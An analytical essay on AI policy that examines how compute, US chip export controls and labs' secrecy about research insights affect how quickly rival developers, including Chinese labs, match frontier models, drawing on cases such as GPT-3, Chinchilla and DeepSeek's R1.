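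Because the export controls have leaked, they have so far been a weak test of how much the labs depend on compute. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a simultaneous clampdown in November 2026 by the US government and American AI companies. A rule announced on 16 November stops data centres abroad from using advanced chips to serve companies headquartered in China. If these measures work and the lag soon grows well beyond nine months, borrowed compute was probably a large part of what kept it short. If they work and the lag stays the same, the labs' own efficiency deserves more of the credit.

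### How the later evidence compares with 2021

In both periods the best models came from developers with a great deal of compute, but having that much compute did not guarantee one of the best models. LaMDA was an example in 2021. If Epoch's estimates are right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower.

Differences in compute should explain more of the differences in results in the later data than they did in 2021. Doubts about scale had slowed Google, but by 2023 nearly every large AI company believed in it. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of 80 to 90%, even if it were accurate for the later models, would therefore be too high for 2021.

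The clearest contrast is in how well a developer could do with less compute. In 2022, EleutherAI used a little under a third of GPT-3's compute, and its model performed well below GPT-3. In 2025, DeepSeek came close to Grok 3 with a hundredth of its compute. DeepSeek was a well-funded company with its own cluster, so it had far more in common with AI21 Labs or Baidu than with EleutherAI, a group of volunteers. It could also draw on several years of published methods, and perhaps on the outputs of stronger models. Rivals trying to match GPT-3 in 2021 had OpenAI's paper but no stronger model to learn from.

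## Would guarding research insights have slowed the rivals?

OpenAI's paper also makes 2021 a poor test of whether secrecy would have slowed rivals. Any developer could learn from it that a much larger model performs much better, and how OpenAI had built one. Because every developer had access to these insights, they can't explain why some succeeded and others failed, even if nobody could have succeeded without them. OpenAI shared only its ideas, which left compute as the biggest barrier. If it had also given away GPUs, engineering skill would probably have looked like the main barrier.

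Cottier's ranking of the obstacles has the same limitation. In his study for Rethink Priorities, he concludes that algorithmic insights were not a significant bottleneck because most of them became public. That conclusion applies to developers who could read OpenAI's papers, so it doesn't show how far Naver or AI21 Labs would have got without them.

OpenAI kept the ideas behind GPT-3 private for a few months. Cottier guesses that it finished training the model in October 2019, seven months before it published the paper. Google had the chips and engineers to build such a model during that time but didn't, which suggests that keeping an insight private can slow even a rival with plenty of compute. But Google stayed slow long after the paper came out, so missing information can't have been its only problem.

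### What could OpenAI have kept to itself?

OpenAI had four things to guard: the fact that scale works, the recipe, the training code, and its engineers' unwritten skill. By 2021, rivals had far more access to some of these than to others.

It was fully public that scale works. Kaplan and colleagues published the trend in January 2020, and the GPT-3 paper showed in May what a model far along it could do. This is the hardest of the four to keep secret, because it fits in one sentence and anyone who tries the finished model can see it.

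The recipe, meaning the model's dimensions, training settings and mix of text, was mostly public too. Developers published the design and training settings of all nine models that Cottier studied. He estimates that knowing all the settings reduces the compute needed to copy a model like GPT-3 by 8%, with a 90% interval of 1 to 20%. The biggest improvement to the recipe, Chinchilla's, was not available to anyone until 2022.

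OpenAI kept its training code private, but other companies soon released substitutes. Nvidia had a commercial reason to release one, since it sells the chips people need to run such code. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives a small example of how withholding software may offer little protection. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users could find replacements online.

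The engineers' skill was the least public of the four. Meta's training log, the first detailed record of such work, came out only in 2022. A company can keep this kind of knowledge without a secrecy policy as long as its staff stay, but some of OpenAI's staff left. Geoffrey Irving went to DeepMind in 2019, and Tom Brown, who led the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling-law paper, left to help found Anthropic.

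Cottier has tried to estimate what several of these things were worth to particular developers. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| What OpenAI did | Developer affected | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed GPT-3 and its results | DeepMind and Google | 6 months faster (1 to 18) |
| Published the training settings | EleutherAI | 2 weeks to 1 month faster (he gives both figures) |
| Withheld the training code | EleutherAI | 2 months slower (1 to 6) |
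| Withheld the training code | Meta | 2 weeks slower (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Withheld the data and the software for preparing it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks slower (1 to 10 weeks) |

These are one researcher's best guesses, but the pattern is plausible. Withholding code mainly slows developers with few engineers. The top labs have their own code, and Cottier is 90% confident that seeing someone else's code a year late speeds them up by no more than a month. A strong rival gains most from learning that the project is worth doing.

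### Was the paper riskier than the model?

OpenAI guarded the model but published the paper. According to Shevlane, who interviewed 37 people in and around AI research between 2019 and 2021, the reasoning was that the weights would be hardest for a malicious user to recreate, because training cost so much, and that the paper supposedly contained no really new insight.

Some researchers who worried about advanced AI thought OpenAI had this backwards. They believed the GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's other papers of 2020 showed the field that spending far more on compute brings impressive results. They feared this would speed up progress and leave the world less time to prepare. Connor Leahy of EleutherAI told Shevlane that researchers had considered scaling silly before GPT-3, and that this had usefully slowed progress. He called OpenAI's demonstration "potentially one of the most dangerous things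 anyone has done, ever".

One side was worried about people who would misuse the model, and the other about companies that would build a rival. Someone who wants to flood the internet with fake articles needs a working model and has little use for a paper about one. A company with thousands of GPUs can train its own model and has more use for the paper. OpenAI's decision to publish the paper and withhold the model therefore made sense as protection against misuse, but it did little to slow competitors.

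Shevlane also suspects that labs tend to judge what is risky by what they can control. A lab can fairly easily keep model weights on its own servers, but withholding a paper is harder because researchers build their careers on publications and prefer employers who let them publish.

OpenAI tried to limit the paper's impact. An employee told Shevlane that the company deliberately made the paper long and dull, and OpenAI published no blog post to introduce it. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and early customers posted examples of what it could do, including writing working software. Google searches for "GPT-3" peaked in the week of 19 July, nearly two months after the paper. The term's share of all Google searches was highest in China, followed by South Korea, although few people in China use Google.

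OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights secret by offering the model only through the API, while advertising that scale works. Cottier ranks this publicity as the factor that did most to speed up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software. He isn't sure how much it influenced decisions at the leading labs.

### How long did OpenAI and DeepMind keep quiet?

Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. The GPT-3 paper came out seven months after training and the Gopher paper twelve, and he subtracts about three months from each gap for testing and writing.

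OpenAI delayed publishing partly out of concern about advanced AI. The employee who described the delay to Shevlane didn't think it had achieved much, saying "it's months, it doesn't really count". The wait was also stressful, because another lab might have published first and taken the credit.

Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, but he doesn't say by how much. If a company started work because of GPT-3, as Naver seems to have done, a four-month delay in the GPT-3 paper could have postponed that start by up to four months. The effect of DeepMind's delay is harder to identify. Developers had already announced six other models of GPT-3's size before the Gopher paper appeared, so they hadn't needed the paper to build them.

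If Cottier is right that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind by six months, DeepMind would otherwise have finished Gopher in about June 2021 instead of December 2020. Across his whole interval, that date ranges from January 2021 to June 2022. He also couldn't tell how much of the effect came from the paper, the publicity or inside knowledge. OpenAI could have withheld the paper, but Irving would still have brought what he knew to DeepMind. The paper's own contribution may therefore have been less than six months.

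Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have taken six months to discover the scaling laws or build a model like GPT-3, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. Both the estimate and the interval match his earlier ones. They probably reflect the same judgement, so neither estimate is independent evidence for the other.

EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* reports that OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best. DeepMind caught up in seven months, close to that estimate, but most others took far longer.

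### How long can a secret hold up a rival?

The calculation behind the estimate of the Chinese labs' lag also works for secrets. Suppose an insight cuts the compute needed for some level of performance by a factor of k, and a rival's compute grows g-fold a year. A rival that starts with as much compute as the leader, but without the insight, catches up once its compute has grown k-fold:

delay in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

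According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, going without the threefold saving that Cottier credits to Chinchilla would cause a delay of ln(3) / ln(5) = 0.68 years, or about eight months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, four- to sixfold, puts the delay between 7 and 10 months.

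The result depends much more on whether the rival can keep up that growth:

| Growth in the rival's compute | Insight saves 1.6-fold | Insight saves 3-fold | Insight saves 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 4 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| 2.5-fold a year | 6 months | 14 months | 30 months |
| 1.49-fold a year | 14 months | 33 months | 69 months |

The 1.6-fold column uses the corrected estimate of what Chinchilla was worth for a model of GPT-3's quality. The growth rates in the lower two rows also come from Epoch AI. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Leading labs have grown faster, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that they may capture a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on how fast manufacturers can make chips. The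 rate of 1.49 is for a rival with a fixed budget, which gets more compute only because each dollar buys 49% more chip performance every year.

If the rival can't get more or better chips, g is 1 and the formula gives no finite answer. The rival then has to wait until someone rediscovers the insight or finds another way to save compute.

These figures are illustrative and probably overstate the delay in ordinary conditions, because they leave out any other progress the rival makes. If its methods also improve 3.5-fold a year, roughly the rate of shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found, an eight-month delay shrinks to less than five months. A leak or an independent discovery would shorten it further.

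The formula also applies only to insights that save compute, such as a better recipe. Learning that scale works instead gives a company a reason to buy more compute, so the value of that insight depends on how long the company would otherwise have hesitated, which could have been a long time for Google.

### Why limits on compute make secrets last longer

A government that wants to slow a rival might combine secrecy with limits on chips. If the limits reduce the rival's compute but not its growth rate, the two delays add up. When compute grows fivefold a year, a rival with a seventh of the leader's compute is 14 months behind, and withholding an insight that cuts the compute needed to a third adds another eight months.

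Limits that slow the growth of the rival's computing power have a larger effect. If that growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the same secret delays the rival by 14 months instead of eight. A rival that can't buy more chips also has the most to gain from stealing or reading about an efficient method, so a leak undoes part of what the limits achieved.

OpenAI's attempts to guard GPT-2 and GPT-3 show how much the compute needed to copy a model matters. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake text. Other groups released similar models within four to seven months. GPT-3 took over a hundred times as much compute, and no open copy existed two years after OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI had published the main methods for both models. Copying GPT-3 took longer mostly because it required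 a large cluster, whereas a few graduate students could get enough compute to copy GPT-2.

Those secrets were weights rather than ideas, but a rival short of compute would also struggle to rediscover some ideas, such as the Chinchilla rule.

### How much effort should go into secrecy?

Cottier would prioritize controlling compute. He wants to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, partly by limiting how many developers can build it. He expects growth in compute to remain crucial, and he thinks compute is the easiest ingredient to control. He still wants labs to put some effort into guarding insights, and he considers publishing them more harmful than publishing data, models or code. He thinks secrecy and security would matter more if the cost of compute became less of a barrier while labs kept their models closed.

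He mainly proposes better security at the leading labs and private talks between them about what to publish. He guesses that well-prepared talks would have a 20% chance of keeping secret one insight a year as important as Chinchilla's, with an interval of 1 to 50%. If such an insight delays rivals by eight months, the expected delay is 1.6 months per insight. With the corrected figure for Chinchilla, it is less than one month. But talks cost very little compared with controlling the world's supply of chips, so even a small delay might justify them.

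Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives secrecy far more weight. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, he accepts that so many companies had good models because the basic ideas behind them were public. He expected this to change because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. By his estimate, better algorithms were reducing the compute needed by about a factor of three every year. A lab that kept its advances secret for several years could therefore build up a lead equivalent to having 10 or even 100 times as much compute. He thought the labs' security was so poor that China could easily steal these secrets, which would cancel much of the benefit of the US export controls.

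By the formula, a tenfold saving in compute delays a rival by 17 months if the rival's compute grows fivefold a year, and a hundredfold saving delays it by almost three years. But a lead of that size would consist of many separate insights, and the rival would have to miss nearly all of them throughout that period. Aschenbrenner has a stronger argument that the GPT-3 period is a bad guide to later ones. Rivals caught up in 2021 with the help of published ideas, so their speed isn't evidence of how fast they would catch up with a lab that publishes nothing.

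The same point weakens the best-known argument against secrecy. EleutherAI wrote that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release happened when OpenAI published the paper, because "The only secret was that it was possible". The group argued that if even volunteers with donated compute could build such a model, almost anyone could, and it listed PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA among its examples of companies already doing so. This shows only how quickly an idea spreads after publication, and the volunteers never built a model of GPT-3's size.

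Other objections to secrecy are stronger. Shevlane points out that a developer can't take information back after sharing it, and that recipients can easily pass it on. A lab that offers a model through an API can still change the rules or cut off a customer. Information also leaks. A journalist seems to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 11 months before the company announced it. By contrast, in 2022 Cottier knew of no real theft of a trained model, only an exercise in which Microsoft's own security team took one.

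Secrecy can also prompt other developers to be more open. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all gave the lack of access to models like GPT-3 as a reason for building and sharing their own. Each release then helped the next project. For example, Meta trained OPT-175B partly on text that EleutherAI had collected and published. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. Because of it, a lab that keeps its insights secret does little to slow its rivals if other developers keep publishing what it withholds.

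### What do the leading labs withhold now?

In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the top three labs would publish less in future, and they do. Closed labs now rarely reveal even how many parameters a model has. Mertens and colleagues conclude that part of the progress in efficiency is proprietary, so technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. They also doubt that any firm or country can stay ahead for long without better access to compute.

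The most revealing recent case is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The company showed that scores rose with more training in this kind of reasoning and with more time to work on each problem, but it didn't publish the training method. It also hid the models' full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

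The insight was valuable. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. A lab that never found the method would have fallen 8 points further behind each year, or about seven months of progress at the new pace.

But the training method stayed secret for only about four months. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, and it had skilled engineers and its own cluster. In January 2025, it released R1, which did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. It also published its training method, so any developer could read how to train a reasoning model.

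The current lag of Chinese models doesn't show that secrecy has much effect either, since their shortage of compute could explain the whole lag. But secrecy could still be adding to the lag while smuggled chips and training on American models' outputs shorten it.

Guarding their insights may still help the leading labs in another way, because Chinese developers publish many of their methods. American labs can use DeepSeek's insights as well as their own, while DeepSeek has to rediscover whatever the American labs withhold.
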